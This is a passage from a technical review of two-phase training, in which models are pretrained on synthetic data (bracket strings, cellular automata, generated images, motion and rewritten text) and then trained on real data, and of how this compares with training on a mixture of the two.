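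Hu and colleagues expected a good first phase to have a hierarchical structure, as natural language does, and a rule that a transformer (the standard type of network for language) can learn well enough to apply to longer strings than it trained on. Shuffled brackets have both properties, because counting each kind of bracket separately is enough to check a string. Copied strings have neither, and they raised the loss. Nested brackets fit the theory less well. With 64 kinds, counting is not enough, because the model must also track the order in which the brackets opened. Yet this language worked almost as well as shuffled brackets, and better than nested brackets of a single kind, for which counting is enough.

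Training on brackets for too long made the final model worse at English. Hu and colleagues tried first phases of 500 to 4,000 steps and found that shuffled brackets worked best at 500 steps and nested ones at around 1,000. The final loss is a roughly U-shaped function of the first phase's length. In Li and Zou's simulations, extra data from a poor teacher could also eventually do harm.

The best length is uncertain because 500 steps was the shortest phase they tried, and an even shorter one might have worked better. The learning rate also rose over the first 1,000 steps regardless of the planned length, so a 500-step phase stopped at about half the full rate. Longer phases therefore made larger updates to the weights as well as more of them, and a long phase with a lower learning rate might have done less damage.

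### Automata, list operations and random networks

Hu and colleagues' shuffled strings all obey one rule, but in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated data whose rule changes from one example to the next. A cellular automaton is a grid in which each cell's next state depends on the cells around it, as in Conway's Game of Life. For each example, the team used a small neural network with random weights as the rule, filled a 12-by-12 grid with random states and applied the rule repeatedly. The language model receives the successive grids as tokens, one for each two-by-two patch. It can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones.

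They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 164 million tokens of this data, then on 4 to 13 billion tokens of ordinary data. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

| Second phase | No first phase | More web text first | Brackets first | Automata first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
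| Web text, 9 billion tokens | 14.66 | 14.69 | 14.36 | 13.82 |
| Mathematical web pages, 4 billion | 8.11 | 8.14 | 7.91 | 7.70 |
| Computer code, 13 billion | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

Automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, and chance is an unlikely explanation because each condition was run with four seeds. The lead over brackets is less certain. Each first phase had 164 million tokens, well past the point at which brackets worked best in Hu and colleagues' smaller model, so a shorter bracket phase might have done better. Automata also beat ordinary text in a harder test, giving 5% lower perplexity than a first phase of 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.

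In a longer run, with 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of text, the perplexity advantage lasted to the end. (With abstract control data for robots, training from scratch caught up, as a later section describes.) Scores on reasoning tests improved less consistently. The 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 37.9% of school mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% without the automata. On a collection of reasoning puzzles, its score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but its score with a single attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%.

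Much smaller amounts of synthetic data can be enough. Jiang and colleagues trained models on elementary list operations, such as sorting, merging two lists or removing duplicates (turning "1 2 2" into "1 2"). After 2.1 million tokens of these exercises, a model with about 124 million parameters needed 55% as much C4 text to match the baseline, which had trained on 655 million tokens. For code it needed 67% as much, and for mathematics problems 86%, after 10.4 million tokens of exercises. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also improved.

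In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) took their sequences from 1,000 recurrent networks with random weights. A recurrent network updates an internal state with each token it generates, so even an untrained one produces sequences in which later tokens depend on earlier ones. The team then replaced some of the real text with random tokens. In a 160-million-parameter model, the first phase lowered the final loss by 0.026 with clean text and by 0.052 when half of the text was noise. The gain was also larger on the poorer half of real text sorted by quality.

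These papers measure savings differently. Guo and colleagues' headline figure of 49% leaves out the first-phase tokens, and Lee and colleagues report a speed-up instead of a percentage. Counting tokens from both phases makes the largest savings on web text comparable.

| Study | Parameters | First phase (tokens) | Baseline's text (tokens) | Saving in total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 billion | 33 million | 1.6 billion | 33% |
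| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | 164 million | 98 billion | about 38% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 124 million | 2.1 million | 655 million | about 45% |
| Guo and colleagues, 15% noise | 1 billion | 65 million | 1.6 billion | about 45% |

The harm from a long first phase is less consistent than the savings. Guo and colleagues found that the benefit appeared within a few hundred steps, peaked near 500 and then levelled off. Their sequences came from many different generators, and this variety may protect the model. One or ten random networks gave little benefit at any noise level they plotted, while 100 or more worked well. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because in Lee and colleagues' experiments, automata with 10 or 15 possible states per cell helped most at an intermediate amount of data, while automata with only two states, which allow fewer patterns, kept helping as the data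 grew.

### What the network carries over

A transformer alternates attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Each attention layer contains several heads, which can pick out different tokens. If the model learns to match distant brackets, that skill should be in the attention layers, and it might help the model find the subject of a verb.

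Hu and colleagues used pruning to test whether a model reuses attention heads from the bracket phase when it predicts English. After the bracket phase, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the complete model on English and switched off the other half. The model predicted English better with the bracket heads than with a random half or the half that had mattered least for brackets. It still did worse than the complete model, so English also depends on heads that were less important for brackets.

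Lee and colleagues looked for a more specific skill, the ability to continue a pattern the model has seen once. Induction heads make this possible by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to whatever came next. The researchers gave the models repeated random sequences and counted the heads that behaved this way more strongly than 99% of heads in untrained networks. The automaton-trained models had 22 times as many as untrained ones, or roughly a fifth of all their heads. They therefore start on English with this skill, but the count doesn't measure how much of the later gain comes from it, because language models also develop induction heads from text.

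The sequences might instead help through simple statistics, such as which tokens often appear next to each other. To test this, Guo and colleagues made imitations of their data that kept the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but lost any longer pattern. On clean text, the imitation that kept the frequencies of triples improved the loss by 0.002, compared with 0.026 for the original sequences. Hu and colleagues' imitations of shuffled brackets also did worse than the brackets themselves, but the gap shrank as the imitations preserved longer fragments. Most of the gain therefore seems to require long-range structure.

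A simpler possibility is that any training leaves the weights at a better scale for further training. If so, better-chosen random weights could replace the synthetic data. Lee and colleagues tested this with a 400-million-parameter model. Training from scratch gave a perplexity of 17.83, and adding the automaton phase lowered it to 16.32. Random weights with the same simple statistics as the automaton-trained ones gave 17.77, and a hand-designed starting pattern for the attention layers gave 17.81. Scale therefore accounts for about 4% of the gain.

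The arrangement of the pretrained weights can matter more in very small networks. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys any circuit. Most of the benefit disappeared on recalling an item from a long list and on addition, but some of it survived on sorting and on modelling simple language.

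### Keeping some layers and resetting others

Experiments on the same small networks suggest that the useful structure is in the attention layers. Shinnick and colleagues first trained the networks to copy a sequence, then fine-tuned them to recall an item from a list. Networks that kept all their pretrained weights reached 18.8% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.0% when only the attention layers were kept and everything else was reset to random values before fine-tuning. So the copying phase had produced a very good starting point for the recall task, but the other pretrained layers had prevented the network from using it.

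Jiang and colleagues give results for two kinds of first phase, removing duplicates from a list and predicting a simple cellular automaton. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten seeds.

| Pretrained weights kept | Recall | Addition | Addition, digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| All, from removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
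| Attention only, from removing duplicates | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| All, from the automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| MLP only, from the automaton | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Attention from removing duplicates, MLP from the automaton | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

The second row shows clear negative transfer: learning to remove duplicates cut accuracy on reversed addition from 76.4% to 44.6%, although it helped with sorting. Resetting the MLP layers undid only part of that harm. The combined network in the last row beats the random start on all four tasks, but some results in the table vary widely between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 32 points.

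For language, the studies disagree about which layers to keep. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers lost the most, and that keeping the automaton-trained MLP layers hurt performance on web text. Jiang and colleagues found that the MLP layers were more important than the attention layers for web text and Wikipedia articles, but that attention was more important for pure code. Keeping only the MLP layers reduced the C4 text their model needed from 55% of the baseline's amount to 42%. The two teams used different synthetic data, model sizes and learning rates, any of which could explain the conflict. Until somebody varies these one at a time, the choice of layers is best treated as another setting to tune on held-back real data.

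Guo and colleagues' work suggests that the benefit of the first phase may not be visible in the weights when that phase ends. At the start of text training, their pretrained models had not yet learned to ignore noise: they attended more strongly from one corrupted token to another than models without a first phase did. Within 2,000 steps, this attention had fallen below the level in the other models, where it was rising. The first phase changed what the models later learned from noisy text.

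### Synthetic databases

Real tables of records are also hard to get for training, because companies rarely publish their databases. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables. Users normally don't fine-tune it. They include the real table in the input, and the model predicts the missing entries from the examples in that table. Den Breejen and colleagues later fine-tuned models of this type and, in the title of their 2025 paper, called the resulting models "excellent tabular data classifiers".

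A company's database usually consists of several linked tables. A shop might have one for customers, one for products and one for purchases, where each row in the purchases table points to a customer and a product. *PLUREL* (Kothapalli, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) generates such databases from scratch, without referring to any real business. It draws a random layout of tables, sets which rows point to which, and fills the columns using random cause-and-effect rules, with trends and cycles over time.

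They trained a transformer to predict hidden cells in 1,024 of these databases, using 4 billion tokens. They then continued training on five real databases and tested on a sixth, rotating until each of the six had been the test database once. The model saw no training examples from the test database in this phase, but the team used that database's validation data to choose when to stop. The classification scores below are AUROC, in percent, and the regression scores are R², the percentage of variation the model explains.

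| Task | Real only | Synthetic only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 classification tasks | 69.2 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Average of 8 regression tasks | 22.6 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Will a forum user stay active? | 78.9 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Clicks on a classified-ads site | 54.7 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Will a fashion customer stop buying? | 67.4 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| Outcome of a clinical trial | 54.4 | 53.8 | 51.8 |
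| Adverse events in a trial (R²) | 1.9 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

Two-phase training did better on 14 of the 18 tasks. The average gain in regression is about five times its standard error over three seeds, but the gain in classification is less than twice its standard error. The last four rows show the tasks where the synthetic first phase hurt performance. Only the drop on fashion customers is large compared with the variation between seeds. The result for clicks is less certain but more worrying, since 47.9 is worse than guessing.

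Kothapalli and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the lack of meaningful column names in the synthetic data. Real columns have names such as "price", which the transformer reads, but the synthetic columns have only numbers for names. An earlier study of the same architecture also found that removing the names hurt performance on the tasks that got worse here. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require synthetic databases with meaningful names. The effect can differ between tasks on the same database, since synthetic pretraining improved sales forecasts for the same fashion retailer from 16.0 to 20.0.

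The team also tried a starting model trained on 16 billion tokens from 512 databases. It scored lower than the other starting model before the real phase, with averages of 66.8 and 13.9, but slightly higher afterwards, at 70.5 and 26.7. A model's score before fine-tuning was again a poor guide to its value as a starting point. With only 8 to 32 synthetic databases, training on more tokens from them eventually raised the loss on real databases, much as training on too many brackets raised the loss on English. This problem largely went away with hundreds of databases.

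### When the real data are truly scarce

None of these second phases uses as little data as a few dozen photographs or robot demonstrations. Kothapalli and colleagues come close in one sense, because five databases are very few for learning what databases have in common, even if each has many rows. The recall and arithmetic experiments used small networks but plenty of fine-tuning data, because a program generated fresh examples throughout, about ten million for most tasks.

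Jiang and colleagues ran the smallest experiments with real text. They fine-tuned their 124-million-parameter model on 15 million tokens of Wikipedia articles or 105 million tokens of Java code, going through the data several times. Training it briefly beforehand on merging lists or removing duplicates improved its predictions on both, while sorting helped only on Wikipedia. This is encouraging because the Wikipedia set has far fewer tokens than the model has weights, though it is still roughly as long as a hundred novels.

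The percentage savings from the larger studies probably don't carry over to projects with little text. They were measured at the flat end of the learning curve, where reaching a slightly lower loss takes much more text. Over Lee and colleagues' longest run, the advantage in perplexity stayed about the same while the saving in tokens grew. With little text, a project is still on the steep early part of the curve, where the same improvement in loss would save a smaller share of the tokens.

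Pretraining on abstract data also leaves a model to learn word meanings from the real text, which is a problem when that text is small. A language model stores what it learns about each token's meaning in a list of numbers called an embedding. Jiang and colleagues reset these embeddings before the text phase, because tokens in a sorting exercise have nothing to do with English words. Their model therefore had to learn about 39 million weights from real text alone. This is a minor drawback with hundreds of millions of tokens, but in a few thousand sentences most words would occur too rarely for the model to learn them.

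For someone with little text, the relevant alternative is therefore a language model already trained on other people's text. These studies didn't make that comparison with a small second phase. The closest is Lee and colleagues' test against 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, but those models then trained on another 9 billion tokens, enough to learn the vocabulary regardless of the first phase. With a small real phase, the words learned earlier would matter much more, and web pages might well work better than abstract patterns. Abstract patterns look more promising when no related model is available, as with an unusual kind of sensor or a custom database format.

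The best length for the first phase may also change when real data is scarce. A few hundred steps were enough in several of these studies, but the models then trained on hundreds of millions of real tokens, which could correct anything they had learned wrongly. A short real phase corrects less, so the first phase may need to be even shorter. But a model also learns less from a small real data set, which leaves more for the first phase to contribute. Hu and colleagues expect the trade-off could differ for languages with little text, but they didn't test this. Since a few hundred steps take almost no compute, a practitioner can try several lengths and compare the fine-tuned models on held-out real examples.

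## Does the first phase work with data produced by generative models?

A generative model's output can contain some of what the model learned from real data. Text from a language model trained on English, for example, contains facts about English that strings of brackets lack. This information is most useful to someone who doesn't have the real data, such as a hospital that downloads Moroianu and colleagues' X-ray generator.

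A generator can't supply facts that were missing from everything that went into it, because its output depends only on its training data, its design, the prompts and chance. If the user already has the generator's training data, the generated data may still help because the user can prompt for exactly the kind of example the task needs, or because a model learns the same content more thoroughly by seeing it in many forms.

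The generator also passes on its mistakes and may never produce some rare cases. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, proved that even unlimited synthetic data with correct labels does not guarantee accuracy on such cases if the network is flexible enough. Their proof uses a classifier that is right wherever synthetic inputs occur and wrong everywhere else. No test on synthetic data can distinguish it from a good classifier. They demonstrated the problem with 32,200 images that four recent generators made as counterparts to ImageNet photographs. One classifier was wrong on at most 0.5% of the generated images and on 99.25% of the real ones.

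They constructed that classifier to be as bad as possible. Ordinarily trained networks that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones. Fine-tuning on real photographs would also immediately reveal such a classifier's errors. But a small real data set is a weak safeguard for rare cases, because it contains few of them too. If a case is missing from both the generator's output and the sixty real photographs, neither phase covers it.

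### Generated movements from existing recordings

Darwish, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Capture Is Not the Target Domain*, wanted a network to recognise people's activities from body-worn motion sensors. For the first phase, they had 24,660 motion-capture recordings, each with a few sentences describing the movement. They also used three generators that turn a sentence into a movement, all trained on these recordings. They prompted each generator with one sentence per recording and repeated this until they had up to 197,280 generated movements. They then calculated what sensors on 24 joints would have measured during each recorded or generated movement.

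The network learned to match movements with their descriptions. The team then fine-tuned it on 18 collections of real sensor data, with one to ten labelled examples per activity. The table gives average F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of an activity's cases that the network finds with the share of its detections that are right. The generated movements come from MotionDiffuse, the generator with the best results overall.

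| Labelled examples per activity | 24,660 recorded | 24,660 generated | 49,320 generated | 98,640 generated | 197,280 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fine-tuning) | 30.7 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 24.3 |
| 1 | 54.5 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| 5 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.6 |

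When the generated set was eight times the size of the real set, pretraining on generated movements led to higher scores after fine-tuning than pretraining on recordings. This held in every comparison with all three generators, by 0.1 to 3.1 points. Without fine-tuning, the generated movements led to lower scores than the recordings at every size. Scores also didn't rise steadily with more generated data. With another generator, MDM, doubling the data lowered the ten-example score from 76.5 to 73.7, and the next doubling raised it to 76.6.

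At equal size, the generated movements did worse than the recordings in 13 of the 15 fine-tuned comparisons, so their advantage depends on quantity. The generators were trained on the same recordings and their prompts came from the same descriptions, so the extra movements added almost no new information about how people move. The gain therefore likely comes from varied repetition. It could also come from longer training, because every run lasted 100 epochs and the largest set therefore got eight times as many updates. Separating the two explanations would require a longer run on the recordings.

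The 15 wins out of 15 are also weaker evidence of a gain than they appear. Darwish and colleagues used one random seed, and all 15 comparisons share the same baseline network, so one unlucky baseline run could account for many of the wins. They also trained no network on the wearable data alone, so the study compares two kinds of pretraining without establishing how much either helps.

More recordings of the same kind would probably not have helped much either. Pretraining on only 40% of the recordings gave fine-tuned scores nearly as high as pretraining on all of them. The researchers conclude that motion capture itself is a poor match for signals from wearable sensors. A generator that imitates motion capture more closely would still have that problem. The researchers suggest prompting the generator for movements that the recordings don't contain.

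### Generated images against retrieved photographs

Image classification provides clearer evidence about targeting. An earlier study found that a network trained on images from Stable Diffusion could outperform CLIP, a widely used network trained on captioned images, even though Stable Diffusion and the CLIP model in that study had both learned from the two billion captioned images in LAION-2B. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had generated images of the things in the test, while LAION-2B covers a much wider range of subjects. A fairer baseline would use the relevant real images from LAION-2B.

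For a test on recognising aircraft types, they searched the collection for captions that name one of the types and kept 139,000 images after filtering. For the synthetic set, a language model wrote captions about the same aircraft, and Stable Diffusion turned them into images. They fine-tuned CLIP on one set or the other, froze it, and trained a new output layer on the real training images that come with the test. This resembles two-phase training, except that the second phase changes only the output layer.

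| Images used to adapt CLIP | Accuracy on aircraft types |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

On aircraft, the retrieved images raised accuracy by 17.8 points, while the same number of generated images raised it by 3.8. Matching 15,000 retrieved images took 33 times as many generated ones. Aircraft were the most favourable case for generated images. On cars, flowers and ImageNet, adding more generated images lowered CLIP's accuracy before the new output layer was added and made little difference afterwards. Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five tests, which were these four and one on textures.

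The CLIP model in this experiment had already trained on LAION-2B, which includes the retrieved photographs. It gained 17.8 points from training again on the relevant images with the aircraft type as the label. Targeting can therefore produce a large gain without any new images. The smaller gain from generated images is probably also due to targeting.

Generated images did worse partly because important details in them were wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many of the generated ones had the wrong engines or wheels, so the images didn't match their labels. Filtering didn't reliably remove such images. The team kept the 30% that CLIP scored as closest to their labels, but CLIP scored some obviously misshapen flutes above the cutoff for real ones.

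Geng and colleagues tested the effect of the generator's artefacts separately by adding noise to the retrieved photographs and having Stable Diffusion remove it. This keeps most of a photograph's content but introduces blurs and other flaws typical of the generator. Even light processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, while only strong processing did much harm on ImageNet, where the classes are broader. Photographs with strong artefacts still worked better than fully generated images, so both the artefacts and the wrong content contributed to the gap.

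The real phase seems to have corrected some of these errors. Training on 15,000 retrieved images or 500,000 generated ones gave the same accuracy with the new output layer, but 39.5% and 28.9% without it. Geng and colleagues suggest that the generated images helped CLIP represent aircraft in general but were too inaccurate to teach it the individual types. The output layer could then learn the types from real labels. Fine-tuning the whole network on real images might correct more errors, but they didn't test that.

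Retrieval requires access to the generator's training data, which may be private or too large to download. That data also has to contain enough relevant images. Geng and colleagues cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images and trained a classifier on its output. That classifier outperformed one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION.

### Do newer generators change the result?

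More realistic synthetic images may be worse for training. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compared successive generations of text-to-image models by training classifiers only on their output. Accuracy on real photographs fell consistently with newer models, whose images were individually more realistic but covered less of the variety within each class. Longer, more detailed prompts improved accuracy but made the images even more alike. The study did not test a later phase of training on real images, which might restore some of the missing variety.

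Synthetic images can be better training data than the real images they were made from if they add information those images lack. *SynGallery* (2026) used studio photographs from a museum catalogue to make synthetic views of how 4,898 paintings would look in a gallery. Training on the synthetic views gave a score of 73.5 for recognising individual paintings, compared with 67.2 for training on catalogue photographs, with 12,403 images in each case. The synthetic views add knowledge of how a flat picture looks from several viewpoints, which the studio photographs don't contain.

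Researchers who train image generators on other generators' output have found a similar trade-off between speed and quality. In *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a new generator learned much faster from an older one's images than from real photographs, but it also picked up the older one's malformed lettering. Adding good photographs corrected this. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) likewise found that training on mostly synthetic images gave faster progress early on, while training on mostly real ones led to more realistic output in the end. Neither comparison tested training on synthetic images first and real ones later, although the results might seem to favour that order.

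### Rewriting a limited supply of text

Text allows more varied repetition, because a language model can express the same facts in many ways. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 2.2 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of the recommended amount for its size. Repeated passes over the text eventually stop helping. Their method, SynPro, adds versions of the documents that a second language model has either rephrased or converted to another form, such as questions and answers.

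They trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding text that was well written, faithful to the source and likely to teach the main model something. When the main model stopped improving, they updated the rewriting model to focus on what the main model had not yet learned.

They then fine-tuned the main model on FLAN, a standard collection of tasks with instructions and answers. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of language understanding, common sense and knowledge. RePro, an earlier method of theirs, only rephrases.

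| First phase | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real text, repeated | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| Real text and RePro's versions | 53.2% | 54.2% |
| Real text and SynPro's versions | 55.8% | 56.6% |

SynPro outperformed plain repetition by 4.1 points before fine-tuning and still led by 3.7 points after. Before fine-tuning, a model trained on 56.8 billion tokens of real text with no limit on fresh data scored 55.6%, slightly below SynPro.

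This test favours SynPro because Yu and Xiong had also used FLAN to estimate which rewritten texts would be most useful, so they had partly fitted the first phase to the data of the second. A different fine-tuning set would be a stricter test. The first phase contained the real text as well as the rewritten versions, so the result doesn't apply directly to a purely synthetic first phase.

The rewriting model could have added knowledge of its own, since it had trained on far more text than the main model. To check, the team replaced it with a version of the main model that had seen only the limited web text and FLAN. This smaller experiment used 400 million parameters and 0.8 billion tokens of real text. Plain repetition scored 46.8%, SynPro with the usual rewriting model 50.3%, and SynPro with the replacement 49.8%, so about 86% of the gain remained. Other pretrained models still scored the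 rewritten text for quality and faithfulness, so some outside knowledge may have entered through those scores.

Yu and Xiong also removed the reward for faithfulness, which left the rewriting model freer to add material from outside the source. The score fell from 50.3% to 48.5%. Both results suggest that most of SynPro's gain comes from repeating the real text in varied forms.

### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

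A language model can also write documents from scratch. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with rephrasing by training more than 1,000 language models on up to 200 billion tokens each. A model with 7 billion parameters rephrased web pages as clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from a few keywords taken from web pages.

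On their own, rephrased text was no better than ordinary web text and textbooks were clearly worse. The benefits came from mixing them with web text. When the data budget was large, a model trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as one trained on web text alone. With one-third textbooks, a billion-parameter model overtook the web-only model after about 20 billion tokens, but with two-thirds textbooks it did worse. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30% in most cases, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

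All of these runs had a single stage, with no real-only phase afterwards, so they can't show how much of the textbooks' disadvantage fine-tuning would remove. Li and Zou also showed for linear regression that a fixed synthetic share can itself leave a permanent error. The difference between the two kinds of text is still informative, because a rephrased page takes its content from a real document, while a textbook chapter written from keywords has to rely on what the generator learned in training. The chapter's content is likely to be narrower and less accurate, which would fit the harm that Yu and Xiong saw when they stopped rewarding faithfulness.

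A larger generator didn't necessarily produce better training text. Kang and colleagues repeated the rephrasing with generators of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from the smallest model. Compared with the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest model produced text that was no better for questions and answers, and worse for encyclopedia-like prose. If the main benefit came from the generator's own knowledge, the largest model should have had an advantage.

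The results only partly support the theory of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rare parts of the original distribution. Some analyses predict harm after only one round of such training. Kang and colleagues found no such harm from mixing in rephrased text, although its vocabulary was slightly narrower than that of web pages. The results for textbooks did match the prediction, especially when the data budget was small.

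### When the generator supplies new information

Machine translation can give a language model content that is missing from the available text in its language. *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data* (2024) translated English web pages into Indian languages and pretrained small models (28 and 85 million parameters) on the translations. These models scored 3.56% lower on language-understanding tasks and 1.51% lower on text-generation tasks than models pretrained on original text. Further pretraining on original text equal to 10% of the clean data improved them considerably.

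This is close to the situation that two-phase training is meant for. The English pages supply facts and topics, the translator supplies knowledge of the target language, and text originally written in that language can correct unnatural phrasing. But the English pages are also more numerous and more varied than the available text in those languages, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of new information from the benefit of more data.

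The evidence is better for the other two sources of gain, targeting and varied repetition, because the generators in those experiments could add little or no new information. CLIP had already trained on the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, so its improvement on aircraft suggests that targeting helped. SynPro kept most of its gain without an outside rewriting model, which suggests that varied repetition helped. The motion study is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the models trained on its largest datasets also received the most training.

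A generator's value also depends on what other data the user can get. Stable Diffusion adds little for someone who can search LAION-2B, but it may give a lot of new information to someone with sixty photographs and no access to that collection. The relevant comparison for the first user is with retrieved images, and for the second it is with the real-only baseline and ImageNet weights. If the generator learned only from the user's own data, as in the motion study, the best comparison is a longer training run on those data with ordinary augmentation.

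## Is it better to train in two phases or to mix the data?

Most experiments so far have compared two-phase training with training on real data alone. The evidence conflicts on whether it also beats mixed training. Theory and some experiments with images and text favour ending on real data alone, while two robotics teams found that mixing works better. Much of the conflict seems to come from how the researchers set the mixing ratio and whether the model could distinguish synthetic examples from real ones.

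### Why a fixed mixture leaves a permanent error

Li and Zou study mixing in the same linear model they use for two-phase training. Real outputs follow the rule θ, and the teacher's outputs follow θ + δ. In the mixed data, a fraction p of the training examples is synthetic, and real and synthetic examples arrive in random order.

One weight is enough to see the problem. Apart from label noise, training on the mixture minimises

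(1 − p)(w − θ)² + p(w − θ − δ)²

which is smallest at w = θ + pδ. The weight settles between the two rules, and more data of both kinds only brings it closer to that compromise. The excess risk that remains is ½p²δ². With a mismatch of 0.5, it is 0.101 if 90% of the examples are synthetic, 0.031 if half are, and 0.001 if a tenth are.

Li and Zou prove that the same thing happens with many weights. As the data grow with p fixed, the excess risk approaches a limit of the order of p² times the squared mismatch, with each direction weighted by its curvature. In their upper bound, the bias and variance depend on the total number of examples, so synthetic data help to reduce both. The disagreement between the two sets of labels acts like extra noise, which averages out and leaves only the steady pull towards the teacher's rule. The limit is of the same order when the weights are averaged over a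 whole run instead of taken from the end, so it doesn't come from a particular learning-rate schedule.

With two phases and the same p, the excess risk goes to zero, because the real phase gradually removes the teacher's errors.

These results describe very large data sets, so they don't settle which method is better with sixty photographs. The one-weight model allows that comparison, although Li and Zou don't make it. Suppose there is enough synthetic data to learn the teacher's rule exactly, but only n real examples, whose labels have noise variance σ². If training repeats the real examples often enough to keep their share at 1 − p, the final weight is an average of the teacher's weight and the best fit to the real examples, in proportions p and 1 − p. Its expected squared error is

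p²δ² + (1 − p)²σ²/n

Two-phase training also ends at a weighted average of the teacher's weight and the real labels. The learning rate and the number of real steps set the proportions, so in a model with one weight, the two methods can reach exactly the same result if both are well tuned. The table shows the squared error for δ = 0.5 and σ² = 3.

| Real examples | Real data alone | Half synthetic | Best synthetic share | Error at the best share |
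|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 120 | 0.025 | 0.069 | 9% | 0.023 |
| 1,200 | 0.0025 | 0.063 | 1% | 0.0025 |

An equal mixture of synthetic and real data halves the error with 12 real examples but makes it 25 times larger with 1,200. The permanent error therefore comes from keeping the synthetic share fixed while the real data grow, and can be avoided by lowering that share as real data arrive.

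In this model, when there are many directions, two-phase training has an advantage that tuning p can't match. A short phase on real data mainly corrects the directions in which the inputs vary most, whereas training on a mixture makes the same proportional compromise between real and synthetic data in every direction it has had time to fit.

### Experiments with images and text

Li and Zou tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The teacher was a small image network trained for only five epochs on 5,000 of the photographs. It relabelled other photographs, so the synthetic and real inputs looked alike and only the labels differed. The team trained a five-layer student on 200 to 20,000 examples, up to 90% of them labelled by the teacher, and repeated every run with three seeds.

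With mixing, the test loss soon levelled off, and at a higher value when the synthetic share was larger. With two phases, it kept falling, and in the larger runs it ended lower than with mixing. The difference was small even though the teacher was poor and the conditions matched the theory well.

Their language experiment used the 16-million-parameter model described earlier and synthetic text generated by DistilGPT-2 at a temperature of 1.5. The synthetic share was 30%, 60% or 90%, and the longest runs used 393 million tokens. Mixed training stayed clearly worse than training on real text alone, especially at 90%, but two-phase training came close to the real-text result in the longest runs.

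The experiment shows that order matters, because mixing and two-phase training used the same amounts of real and synthetic text. It doesn't show that the synthetic text did harm, because the model trained only on real text also had more of it. All runs had the same total length, so at a synthetic share of 90% the real-only model had ten times as much real text as the others.

The same problem affects their evidence on model size. In theory, mixing harms a larger model more because it can represent finer details of the teacher's mistakes. The team measured how much higher the loss was with 90% synthetic data than with none, for networks of several sizes. The gap grew with model size in the image networks, and in the language models when the amount of text was small or intermediate. But the runs with 90% synthetic data also had only a tenth as much real data, and the gap may have grown because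 having less real data harms larger models more.

### Robots learn better from a mixture

The strongest evidence for mixing comes from robots that learn to imitate demonstrations. In the pushing experiments by Wei and colleagues, a planning program that finds nearly the best path produced the simulated demonstrations, while a person steered the physical robot to produce the real ones. The two sets of demonstrations therefore differed in movement as well as appearance.

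The team trained policies on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations and up to 2,000 simulated ones. With 10 real demonstrations, the policy trained only on real data succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best mixed policy succeeded in 14. With 50, the real-only policy succeeded in 10 trials and the best mixed policy in 19. With 150, the real-only policy succeeded in every trial, so adding simulated data could not raise the success rate.

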